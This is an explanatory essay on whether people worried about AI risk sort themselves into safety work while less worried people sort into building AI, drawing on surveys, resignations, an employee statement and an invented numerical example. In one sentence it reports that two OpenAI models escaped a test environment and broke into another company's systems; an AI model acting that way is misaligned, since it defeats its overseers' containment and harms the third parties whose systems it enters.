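# Do pessimists select themselves into AI safety work as optimists do into AI building?

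## The two selection claims and the objection from symmetry

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Some researchers think more powerful successors could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, while others think this very unlikely. People in the field call a person's stated probability of such an outcome their risk estimate or, more flippantly, their p(doom). These estimates range from close to zero to over ninety percent, and nobody can run an experiment to settle who is right.

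When experts disagree this much, outsiders tend to ask how the experts came to hold their jobs. Critics of the AI companies argue that people who think the technology very dangerous mostly decline to build it, so the people who do build it, and who decide how fast to go, are those who fear it least. This is the claim of optimist selection. Pessimist selection is the matching claim about the critics' own side, that hardly anyone devotes a career to preventing a disaster they don't expect, so AI safety fills up with the people who fear AI most. The symmetry objection is that if optimist selection is a reason to distrust the companies' reassurances, pessimist selection is just as good a reason to distrust the warnings.

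### Builders and safety workers

A builder, here, is someone who advances the capabilities of frontier AI, or who decides to fund or release it. Builders include engineers who train models, executives who choose launch dates and investors who pay for the computers. A safety worker is someone whose main work is reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Some test models for dangerous abilities, some look for ways to keep control of systems smarter than their makers, and some draft regulation.

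The groups overlap, because AI companies employ safety staff. There are not many of them. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) guessed that the people who focus on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. But builders pay their salaries, and some of their findings make the products better as well as safer. People also move between safety and other roles. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of recruiting in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), had earlier been the company's head of Preparedness, a job about catastrophic risks. Safety workers inside companies are hard to fit into either selection claim, because they are worried enough to want the work but not worried enough to refuse the employer.

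### Selection, incentives and learning

If nearly everyone in a line of work shares an opinion, this could have come about in at least three ways, and people arguing about AI often fail to distinguish them.

Selection is the simplest. People who already held the opinion joined, or stayed when others left, and nobody changed their mind. The staff of a dog shelter like dogs more than most people do, and they liked dogs before they applied. Something of the kind seems to happen at OpenAI. In the comments under *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, an employee who posts as leogao reports that many people worried about extinction refuse to join the company, and that people who care a lot often leave, in large part because of the stress. So there is selection at the door and more of it afterwards. (The same employee thinks that for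 most people a job is just a job, and that they have no strong beliefs about where their work is heading. Selection can tilt a workforce without making it a workforce of believers.)

An incentive effect is a change in what people believe or say because of the money, status or belonging that their work brings. It is hard to observe on its own because people usually choose the side that rewards them. Competitive debating avoids this problem because the organisers assign sides by lot. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. After learning their side, debaters had fifteen minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true and how likely their side was to win the parallel debates in other rooms, with prizes for accuracy.

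Debaters were already more inclined to believe the facts that suited their side, and more confident in its case. Neither an hour of hearing the opposing arguments nor a tenfold increase in the prize removed the effect. It was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation on two of the three measures, and roughly a fifth of what laboratory studies had found. Still, it appeared in experienced debaters who knew their sides had been assigned at random, and the random assignment means selection can't explain it. AI careers last much longer than the debaters' fifteen minutes, and the debates can't show whether the effect grows with time and salary.

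People make the charge against both camps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of AI systems that pursue goals on their own, says such systems are being developed partly because people tend to ignore whatever would stop them from seeing themselves as doing good. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that doomsaying has its own rewards.

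A learning effect is a change in belief that comes from studying the question. For example, economics students give less to charity than other students, which could be because economics attracts less generous people (selection) or because studying it makes people less generous (learning). In *Selection or indoctrination*, Bauman and Rose (2011) used University of Washington records that followed students' donations to social programmes alongside their training in microeconomics. Economics majors were less likely to donate, but the training had no detectable effect on them, so the study attributes their lower giving to selection. Among students majoring in other subjects, the training reduced giving. Bauman and Rose call this indoctrination, though whether a change of mind looks like learning depends partly on what one thinks of the material taught.

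Counting who changed their mind can mislead. The philosophy of religion has far more believers than other branches of philosophy, as De Cruz (2018) points out in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, and a sceptic might suspect that believers simply choose the subject. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, quotes De Cruz's figures on changes of belief among these specialists. Of those surveyed, 17 (12.2%) had gone from religious belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates who had just met the objections to theism, and 13 (9.4%) had gone the other way. Most of the respondents were theists, as Rasmussen notes, so the 17 could be a smaller share of the believers than the 13 were of the non-believers, even though the raw counts slightly favour atheism.

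Opinion surveys about AI are easy to misread in the same way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for instance, found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Reading about those ideas may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them.

The difference matters to an outsider who wants to know how much a group's opinion is worth. Under selection, every member may still have reasoned well before joining, but the number who agree is no longer good evidence, since a group that admits only the worried will be full of worried people whatever the truth is. Incentive effects also weaken each member's testimony, because someone under strong enough pressure would say much the same thing if the facts were different. If the members agree because of what they learned, their agreement is some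 evidence, at least if what they studied was sound and they weren't reading only one side. A single person can go through all three. A student with a mild worry about AI might read more, become convinced, take a safety job, and then find it professionally awkward to become less convinced.

### Gloomy people and worried people

"Pessimist" can mean someone who expects most things to go badly, or someone who expects one particular thing to go badly. An engineer who condemns a bridge is a pessimist about that bridge, but may be cheerful about everything else. Pessimist selection is a claim about the specific belief that AI is dangerous. The claim that AI safety attracts people of gloomy temperament is a different one and would need different evidence.

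Whether safety workers' worry comes from a gloomy temperament or a specific belief about AI affects how much selection undermines it. A gloomy temperament has nothing to do with AI, so worry that came from it would be evidence about the workers and not about the technology. Such a temperament should also lead them to predict disasters in other areas that don't happen. A specific belief has neither implication, since it could rest on a good argument or a bad one.

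Working on safety also doesn't require an extreme view. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, said in a 2019 interview that he saw about a 90% chance of AI systems being safe without additional intervention. In 2022, Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at 10 to 20% and thought that was high enough to obsess over. Both expected things to turn out all right, but people can work to reduce a risk they consider unlikely, just as they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Safety researchers usually need a fair amount of hope too, since it makes little sense to spend years on a problem they think is hopeless.

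"Optimist" is just as ambiguous. Several leading builders have given risk estimates that would alarm most people. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes one way such people come to build AI anyway. In what it calls benevolent preemption, a builder who thinks his rivals are more careless concludes that the world is safer if he builds it first. He may be quite pessimistic about AI in general but optimistic about AI that he controls.

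Some of the most important builders think AI poses some danger, so the crude form of optimist selection, that builders see no danger, is false of them. A more careful form still holds, which is that people are more likely to become and remain builders if they estimate the risk to be lower, or if they have found some reason to think that their own participation improves matters. The first condition is optimist selection in the strict sense, and the second is a related kind of optimism that has much the same effect on who builds AI. A survey that asked only for risk estimates would miss the second.

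### The critique of builders

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that optimists select themselves into AI building in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that some people in 2015 thought controlling a superintelligent machine might be as hard as launching a rocket, and that "None of them founded OpenAI." According to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say they had spoken to many of the AI companies' founders beforehand, almost all the founders had seen the arguments for danger and had found some way to convince themselves that it would be fine. Founders of any new company tend to overrate their chances, which is part of why they found one, but founders of AI companies are also taking a risk for everyone else. The unilateralist's curse, described by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) in *The Unilateralist’s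 Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, turns this observation about founders into an argument about risk. Suppose that several people can each take some step that would affect all of them, and that each wants only the common good. If everyone acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because only one person needs to think it a good idea. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much, given that every other bidder thought the item was worth less. If nine laboratories judge a system too dangerous to release and a tenth disagrees, the tenth will release it, and is quite likely the one that made the mistake.

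The critique does not depend on anyone being greedy or dishonest. But its evidence about particular founders comes largely from two people who have spent years warning about AI, which leaves that evidence open to the symmetry objection.

### The symmetry objection in three strengths

Defenders of fast AI development seriously make this objection. In one version, from the debates over slowing AI down, the defender argues that people who favour speed have psychological reasons to play down the risks, and people who favour a pause have reasons to play down the benefits. Because the risks and benefits are both large, the defender sees no compelling reason to think that one camp deceives itself much more than the other. The defender grants that the people pushing hardest are probably the least worried, and could therefore drag everyone into a disaster, but replies that the most worried might equally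 hold everyone back and delay the benefits for far too long. For the defender, which danger deserves more attention depends on whether rapid progress is good or bad on balance, and the defender would rather argue about that than about anyone's psychology.

The claims here vary widely in strength. The mildest is that safety workers, too, took their jobs partly because of what they already believed. A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made this point about surveys of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI. The commenter wrote that citing their worries without a caveat is like citing specialists in the philosophy of religion to show that most philosophers are theists. This seems right, since it would be strange if beliefs about AI kept some people out of building it but had no influence on who went into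 safety. The same decision may often have both effects. A researcher who turns down a job at a laboratory out of worry, and takes one at a safety institute, makes the builders a little more optimistic on average and the safety workers a little more pessimistic.

A stronger claim is that the two groups' testimony cancels, so an outsider should ignore both. This does not follow, because cancelling requires the biases to be about equal in size and the testimony to contain little else. Suppose someone buying a house has one survey from the seller and another from the seller's rival. She shouldn't take either on trust, but both may still be useful. She can check which of them gives measurements, and if the seller's own surveyor admits to rot in the roof, she should believe him. De Cruz similarly argues that upbringing and other influences irrelevant to the truth of a philosopher's beliefs give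 some cause for worry but are not all equally harmful. If the testimony about AI did cancel completely, the outsider would lose the reassurances as well as the warnings, and a builder who wants to go ahead still needs the reassurances.

The strongest claim is moral. It holds that everybody chooses work that fits their beliefs, so safety workers are in no position to reproach builders for doing it. But the reproach also concerns what builders do with their beliefs and whom that affects. Suppose two people misjudge the thickness of the ice on a lake by the same amount. One thinks it is thinner than it is, stays on the shore and misses an afternoon's skating. The other thinks it is thicker than it is and drives a full bus across. Their errors may have equally silly causes, but the passengers have a complaint against the driver that nobody has against the person on the shore. The comparison would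 change if the cautious person could close the lake to everyone, for years, when people needed to cross it. How much of that kind of power safety workers have depends on institutions, and can't be inferred from the fact that they were worried before they took the job.

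## How beliefs about risk sort people into building and safety work

Someone's opinion of AI risk can affect their career when they first hear that AI might be dangerous, when they choose a field, when an employer decides whether to hire them, and every year after that, when they decide whether to stay. The effect at each stage may be slight, but effects in the same direction add up, so two groups drawn from one population can end up with very different average opinions without anybody changing their mind.

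### Hearing of the problem and choosing a career

People who have never heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe can't decide to spend their careers preventing one, but they can easily become builders. Hardly anyone outside a fairly small community says "capabilities research" instead of "AI research", and a student who likes mathematics and programming may go into it much as she might go into chip design, with no view on extinction. Safety workers have nearly always heard the argument and found it at least somewhat convincing, while builders didn't need to do either.

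A high risk estimate makes safety work look more valuable and building look worse. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works at Google, says he dedicated his career to safety because he believes highly capable AI could go very well or very badly for humanity, in a comment reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A low estimate has a weaker effect, because it removes an obstacle to building AI without supplying a reason to do it. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to go into safety work, which almost requires some worry, but still needs another reason to build AI, such as the salary or the hope of curing diseases.

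Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews researchers at the frontier AI companies off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" has become an insult in Silicon Valley and that it keeps impressionable young people out of safety work. She thinks technical safety research suffers less from this, partly because eminent scientists have voiced the same fears. If she is right, the insult probably strengthens the selection of pessimists into safety work, because mildly worried people are the easiest to put off and those who still enter the field will tend to be very worried.

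### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose 10,000 people have the training to work in AI. 1,000 of them put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, 6,000 put it at 5% and 3,000 put it at 0.5%, so the average is 5.15%. Most of them will go into neither safety work nor building. The rest will enter one or the other at rates that depend on how high they already thought the risk was.

| Risk estimate | People | Enter safety work | Enter building |
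|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 5% (50 people) | 2% (20 people) |
| 5% | 6,000 | 0.5% (30 people) | 8% (480 people) |
| 0.5% | 3,000 | 0.05% (1.5 people) | 12% (360 people) |
| Total | 10,000 | 81.5 people | 860 people |
| Average estimate | 5.15% | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Safety workers' average estimate of the risk from AI is (50 × 20 + 30 × 5 + 1.5 × 0.5) ÷ 81.5, or about 14.1%. The builders' average is (20 × 20 + 480 × 5 + 360 × 0.5) ÷ 860, or about 3.5%, roughly a quarter as high. Sorting alone produces this gap, so an outsider who polled both groups would be wrong to infer that the safety workers had discovered something or that the builders' salaries had corrupted them.

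The example supports the symmetry objection and even goes beyond it. The builders' average is 1.7 percentage points below that of the whole population, while the safety workers' average is 9 points above it, so the builders are a much better guide to what trained people in general believe. The averages differ in this way because the most worried people are a hundred times as likely as the least worried to go into safety, whereas the least worried are only six times as likely as the most worried to build. The size of the field also matters, though less directly. A field that needs many people has to recruit from the middle of the range, while one that takes fewer than one person in a hundred can fill up with people of unusual opinions, although its opinions would be typical if it recruited at random.

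Safety workers' average estimate is further from the population's than builders' is, but how much further depends partly on the measure. Estimates can't go below zero, so even if every builder came from the least worried group, their average would be only 4.65 points below the population's. The contrast is smaller as a ratio: the safety workers' average is 2.7 times the population's, and the builders' is about two thirds of it. The comparison also depends on the entry rates, which nobody has measured. If the three groups, from most to least worried, entered building at 0.1%, 2% and 12%, the builders' average would be about 1.7%, less than a third of the population's. Builders would then be the more distorted group by ratio, although there would still be nearly six times as many of them as safety workers. So the lesson about small fields holds only if entry into them also depends more strongly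 on beliefs about risk. That seems likely for AI safety, since people can take an engineering job without much of an opinion about extinction.

The example also can't show which group is right, because the true risk could be 20%, 0.5%, or some other number. Even the population's average isn't especially reliable, since people who train in AI have already chosen the field and probably like it more than most people do.

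### Hiring for convenient beliefs

Employers also sort people by their beliefs about risk. The essay *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* describes how a company could end up with a staff whose beliefs suit its finances, even if nobody in it lies or plots. Suppose the company can either go ahead with something that has a 10% chance of destroying the world, or hold back and certainly lose a fifth of its market share. If it cared only about money, it would go ahead, because the end of the world is no worse for its accounts than bankruptcy. Employees who knew the risk would presumably object, but suppose they don't know it and their guesses are scattered around 10%. If the company hires only people whose guesses are low enough to make the gamble seem acceptable, all its employees will sincerely favour going ahead because they all underestimate the risk.

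Interviewers at AI companies who look for enthusiasm or team fit may turn away applicants worried about extinction without ever thinking about risk. Competition may have the same effect, since a company that happens to hire this way will have fewer arguments about whether to go ahead and may outgrow its rivals.

The essay is meant to show that such a company could exist, not how common the process is. Leogao, an OpenAI employee who comments under it, thinks selective hiring is very real, but describes worried people ruling themselves out rather than the company rejecting them. Leogao knows of only one person whose firing might count as punishment for acting on fears about extinction, and calls the circumstances complicated. The company's preferences show more in which projects it funds. According to leogao, a safety project gets a huge boost if it can also improve the model or prevent an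 embarrassing failure in a current product, so people drift towards such projects. Another commenter warns that the theory could become impossible to refute, because a believer could respond to a study that found no bias in hiring by saying that the real bias was more indirect.

The same thing can happen at a safety organisation. A charity trying to prevent an AI catastrophe will want staff who care about its mission, and an applicant who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand may not get the job, however good her reasons. The staff will then all sincerely agree that the risk is serious. An outsider can therefore infer very little from the sincerity of staff, at the charity or the company, about whether the hiring was biased.

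### Why worried people build anyway

Some people with high estimates of AI risk still build AI, and Sun's interviews suggest why. In conversations of about an hour, she asked researchers, among other things, what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average marks. Almost all of them had no idea. They called it a scary time and expected many jobs to disappear, but they went on building. Some were optimistic about what AI would eventually do for humanity. Others thought the technology was coming whatever they did, or wanted to secure their own future in case AI left everyone else in a "permanent underclass". The interviews show that builders can be quite gloomy about the near future, though fearing unemployment is different from fearing extinction. Sun talked to friends, acquaintances and strangers, so her interviews can't show how common each motive is.

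The belief that AI is coming anyway does the most to weaken the connection between risk estimates and careers. A researcher can put the risk at 20% and see no reason to refuse a job, because she thinks the risk would be the same without her. Leogao says that people at OpenAI use this argument to justify their work. Benevolent preemption also assumes that one's own company is more responsible than its rivals. One commenter under the essay worries that people at so many different AI companies believe this, since they can't all be right. For people who reason this way, their opinion of their employer matters more than their estimate of the danger.

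A few people differ from the rest in what they value. One influential figure told Sun that he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun doesn't think this attitude is common in the companies. But someone with it might expect machines to displace humanity and not consider that a disaster. An outsider would then learn about his preferences from his low risk estimate, but very little about AI.

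### Staying and leaving

Many people worried about AI risk join AI companies, often hoping to improve them, and some later give up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, joined OpenAI hoping that it would behave more responsibly as it came closer to building human-level AI. He gradually lost trust in its leaders and resigned in 2024. According to Time, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, with about $2 million in equity at stake. Jan Leike, who helped lead the company's research on controlling superhuman AI, left the same year. He had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time, until they reached what he called a "breaking point" (Nolan, 2025). Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on long-term risks had left by that August. This is one former employee's count, but leogao also describes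 people who felt sidelined and chose to leave.

Unlike Kokotajlo and Leike, who were safety workers, Jacob Coxon was a builder. For three years he did research at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general knowledge from huge amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the posts in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

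When worried people leave a company, the remaining staff are more optimistic on average. In the invented population, 20 of the 860 builders put the risk at 20%. If all 20 resigned, the average among the remaining builders would fall from 3.5% to 3.1%. If they then went into safety work, the average there would rise from 14.1% to 15.3%. A company that surveyed its staff would get more reassuring results after each such resignation.

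For the same reason, worried people who discourage each other from working in AI research may help produce a field whose members agree there is nothing to worry about. It is harder to say whether any one of them should stay, since that depends on how much influence they would have and what their work would speed up.

Some departures fit this pattern only loosely. Paul Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people want) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then left and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When he announced it, he was looking forward to theoretical research and fairly optimistic about it, but his departure still took a worried person out of OpenAI. By September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, had appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He was still worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm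 Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Someone that worried might refuse a job in pretraining but accept one in oversight.

Other people move from one AI builder to another. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and then founded Anthropic, where Leike now works too. Moves like these may make OpenAI's staff more optimistic and Anthropic's more worried without much changing the average across the industry.

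Public resignations probably also give a skewed impression of which side sorts itself more. A builder who quits out of fear has a strong reason to say so publicly, and Coxon's most alarming post was viewed 24 million times within two days. A safety worker who stops worrying has much less reason to announce it and may just take another job. Even if equal numbers of people left building out of fear and left safety because they felt reassured, outsiders would hear mostly about the frightened builders.

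### Worried people who stay

The best-known evidence against a simple picture of sorting is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, in case the world ever needs to, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

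*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories made on the day of publication, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Many were safety workers, but several worked on pretraining at OpenAI. One of these, David Clyde, wrote that he was quite afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned.

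Sorting can occur even if some builders are worried, and in the invented population about one builder in forty was very worried. The researcher Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, divided the number of signatures from each company by its employee count on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, or about 4% overall. We would expect Anthropic to have the highest rate if worried people had moved there from elsewhere, though its chief executive's decision to sign may also have raised the rate. The 96% who didn't sign weren't necessarily all unworried, since some may never have seen the statement and others may have disliked the proposal.

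Not everyone who signed the statement was very worried. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out how much the signatories disagree in their public comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a planned attempt than an improvised one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Thezvi, who strongly supports the statement, credits its success partly to wording that let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. So a signature is decent evidence that someone takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't reliably indicate that they think the risk is high.

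Worry among senior staff is harder to reconcile with optimist selection. If worried people tend to quit or miss out on promotion, the most senior people should be the least worried. But in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI systems, says that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes this just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had promoted as a generational leap.

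Leogao, by contrast, guessed that the vast majority of staff at OpenAI did not regard extinction from AI as a serious possibility. Marks and leogao may both be right, because leogao was describing the whole workforce of a different company, apparently around the time of GPT-5, while Marks was comparing senior people with junior ones. The senior people may also have joined when few others believed that powerful AI was possible, and many of those few feared it. As the companies grew, they would have hired more people who simply saw AI as a good job. In that case optimist selection would be real among recent recruits but weak among decision-makers, which is nearly the reverse of what critics of the companies usually say. But the worried executives have stayed, so they presumably have the other kind of optimism, about their own part in developing AI.

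Some of the other insiders who supported Coxon are weaker counterexamples than they look, because they have worked on safety, though at companies that build AI. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, leads alignment research at Anthropic. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, says his job there was to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. If pessimists select themselves into safety work, we would expect people in these jobs to be worried.

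### Changes of mind

Self-selection on entering the field can't explain people who changed their minds long after they joined it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the work on neural networks that made today's AI possible, and for decades neither was known for worrying about extinction. In 2023 Hinton left Google at the age of 75 and said he no longer thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. Bengio became alarmed at about the same time and turned his research towards safety. Zeteo reports that by September 2026 Hinton was calling a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate.

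Some builders' views have changed less. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote just before Coxon's resignation that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). His colleague Geoff Penington, who signed the July statement, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wishes they were harder to find.

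Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known AI pessimist, began as an enthusiast, so a belief that AI was dangerous wasn't what drew him to the subject. Around 2000 he wanted to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be good. He has since written about how he came to think this was a mistake.

Changes of mind like these are better evidence of danger than the opinions of people who arrived worried. Hinton and Bengio had reason to be proud of their life's work, and their new opinion implied that it might turn out very badly. Still, a few famous converts don't show which way opinion moves overall. The invented population has more than ten builders for every safety worker. If one person in a hundred on each side changed their mind, the newly worried would outnumber the newly reassured by more than ten to one, even though the arguments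 were equally persuasive in both directions. People can also easily remember the converts and forget the colleagues who didn't change their minds. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who had worked on the same methods for just as long. LeCun still dismissed the fear of extinction after the other two came to share it.

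## What surveys show about worry, familiarity and occupation

Stories about famous converts can't show how common worry is among people who work on AI, or whether it usually comes before or after they choose their job. Surveys cover far more people, but most question each person only once, so they record who is worried but not how they became worried.

Selection can move worried people between jobs, but it can't make anyone worried. If selection alone explains why safety workers worry, the wider population of AI researchers must already include many worried people, some of whom have never studied the question. If safety workers became worried by studying the arguments or through their colleagues, researchers exposed to neither should mostly be unworried. A general survey of AI researchers can test this, as long as worried people weren't much more likely than others to respond.

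### Researchers outside the safety field

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at six of the main venues for AI research, and 2,778 of them (15%, by its own count) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The worst outcome, with human extinction as its example, got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Respondents also answered one of three questions about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe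 loss of human power, and the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Answers varied widely around these medians. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave the disaster at least a 10% chance. Although 68% thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. When asked about other people's fears, 55% of respondents attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

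Over a third of the real researchers put the risk at 10% or more, whereas only one person in ten in the invented population was very worried. Safety organisations could therefore fill every post with researchers who were already worried. Selection alone could produce a worried field, though that doesn't prove it did.

Alarm does not seem to spread easily among researchers. By the time of the 2023 survey, ChatGPT had appeared and two widely signed letters had warned of the dangers of AI. Yet the share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. AI Impacts invited researchers from four more publication venues in 2023, but their opinions were much the same as those of researchers from the original two. Support for safety research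 rose over the longer period, with 49% of respondents wanting society to give it more priority in 2016 and 70% in 2023. Researchers seem to have become more willing to do something about the risk without thinking it any larger.

Seniority made little difference to the 2023 estimates either. If years of work on AI steadily reassured or frightened people, we would expect senior and junior researchers to give different estimates. Their similar estimates are weak evidence against either effect, because people who changed their minds may have left the field and so be missing from the comparison.

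### Who fills in the questionnaire

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part. If fear of extinction made people more likely to answer, the median would be too high, and the survey would be an example of pessimist selection. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks. Most people couldn't have known that questions about extinction were coming. Few left when they found out, since 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page.

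Grace concedes that safety researchers were probably keener than others to take part. To check whether they had raised the result, she used a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. She excluded everyone who had given the subject even moderate thought, leaving people who had, at most, talked about it a few times. Such people are hardly safety workers, and are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire because they feared AI. If frightened respondents had been raising the median, it should have dropped without them, but it stayed at 5%.

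The median could stay at 5% even if the people Grace set aside were noticeably more worried than the rest, because people tend to give rough probabilities as round numbers and many answers are probably exactly 5%. The check also doesn't account for sceptics who don't respond because they find the subject silly. Grace knows of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might be about 10% of the people who didn't respond. If they are, and all of them would have answered zero, the true median would be roughly the 45th percentile of the answers Grace received, which she reports is still 5% on one of the two sets of extinction questions. Many more sceptics would have to be missing to bring the median close to zero.

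The low-engagement answers are unusually good evidence about sorting. These researchers have neither joined the safety field nor read its literature, yet half of them put the chance of disaster at 5% or more, so some worry exists before people have studied the subject or have a career to protect. The answers are weak evidence about AI itself, because a researcher who can't remember thinking about superhuman machines has no special insight into whether they will kill everyone.

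People who choose to attend an event on AI risk can view that risk very differently from AI researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports what the audience at a Harvard event thought before it began, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the researchers who had answered the original. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, against 5%. The event can't have caused this gap, but some of it may come from slightly different wording and from more than two years of progress in AI. Even so, such a self-selected audience is clearly not a random sample, and polling only people like them would give a very distorted picture of what AI researchers think.

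### Framing and funding

A survey's questions can be flawed even when its respondents are well chosen. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complaining that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some of them told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything, which not every AI researcher believes. He thought almost any result from those questions could support alarming conclusions. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, regretted taking part in the survey.

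Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the question with five outcomes, but not to the most general extinction question, which asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause extinction or something like it. Respondents who doubted that such machines would ever exist could include that doubt in their estimates, and the median was still 5%.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object more broadly, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how unsure they are. Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough, but replies that governments have to act on guesses about AI anyway. She adds that even if the numbers are unreliable, the survey disproves the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. She also points out that half of the respondents answered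 questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before extinction came up.

The critics are right that wording can change survey answers a lot. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, which should be nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Answers about extinction varied far less with wording, but the questions were also similar. Each asked for the probability of a terrible outcome, and a person who finds the idea absurd may still enter 1% or 5%. Surveys with other questions give different impressions. In 2022, 36% of a sample of computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

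Some critics suspect that AI Impacts skews its surveys to please funders who fear AI. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of it also goes to paying respondents, so that a wide range of people answer. She says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it for donors. This answers the charge of deliberate distortion well. But people who run surveys about extinction usually do so because the subject worries them, so pessimist selection may affect which questions get asked even if it hardly affects who answers. Their critics also have preferences. O'Donovan's team at University College London, which studies responsible innovation, would like policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public.

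### The one thing that worries researchers most

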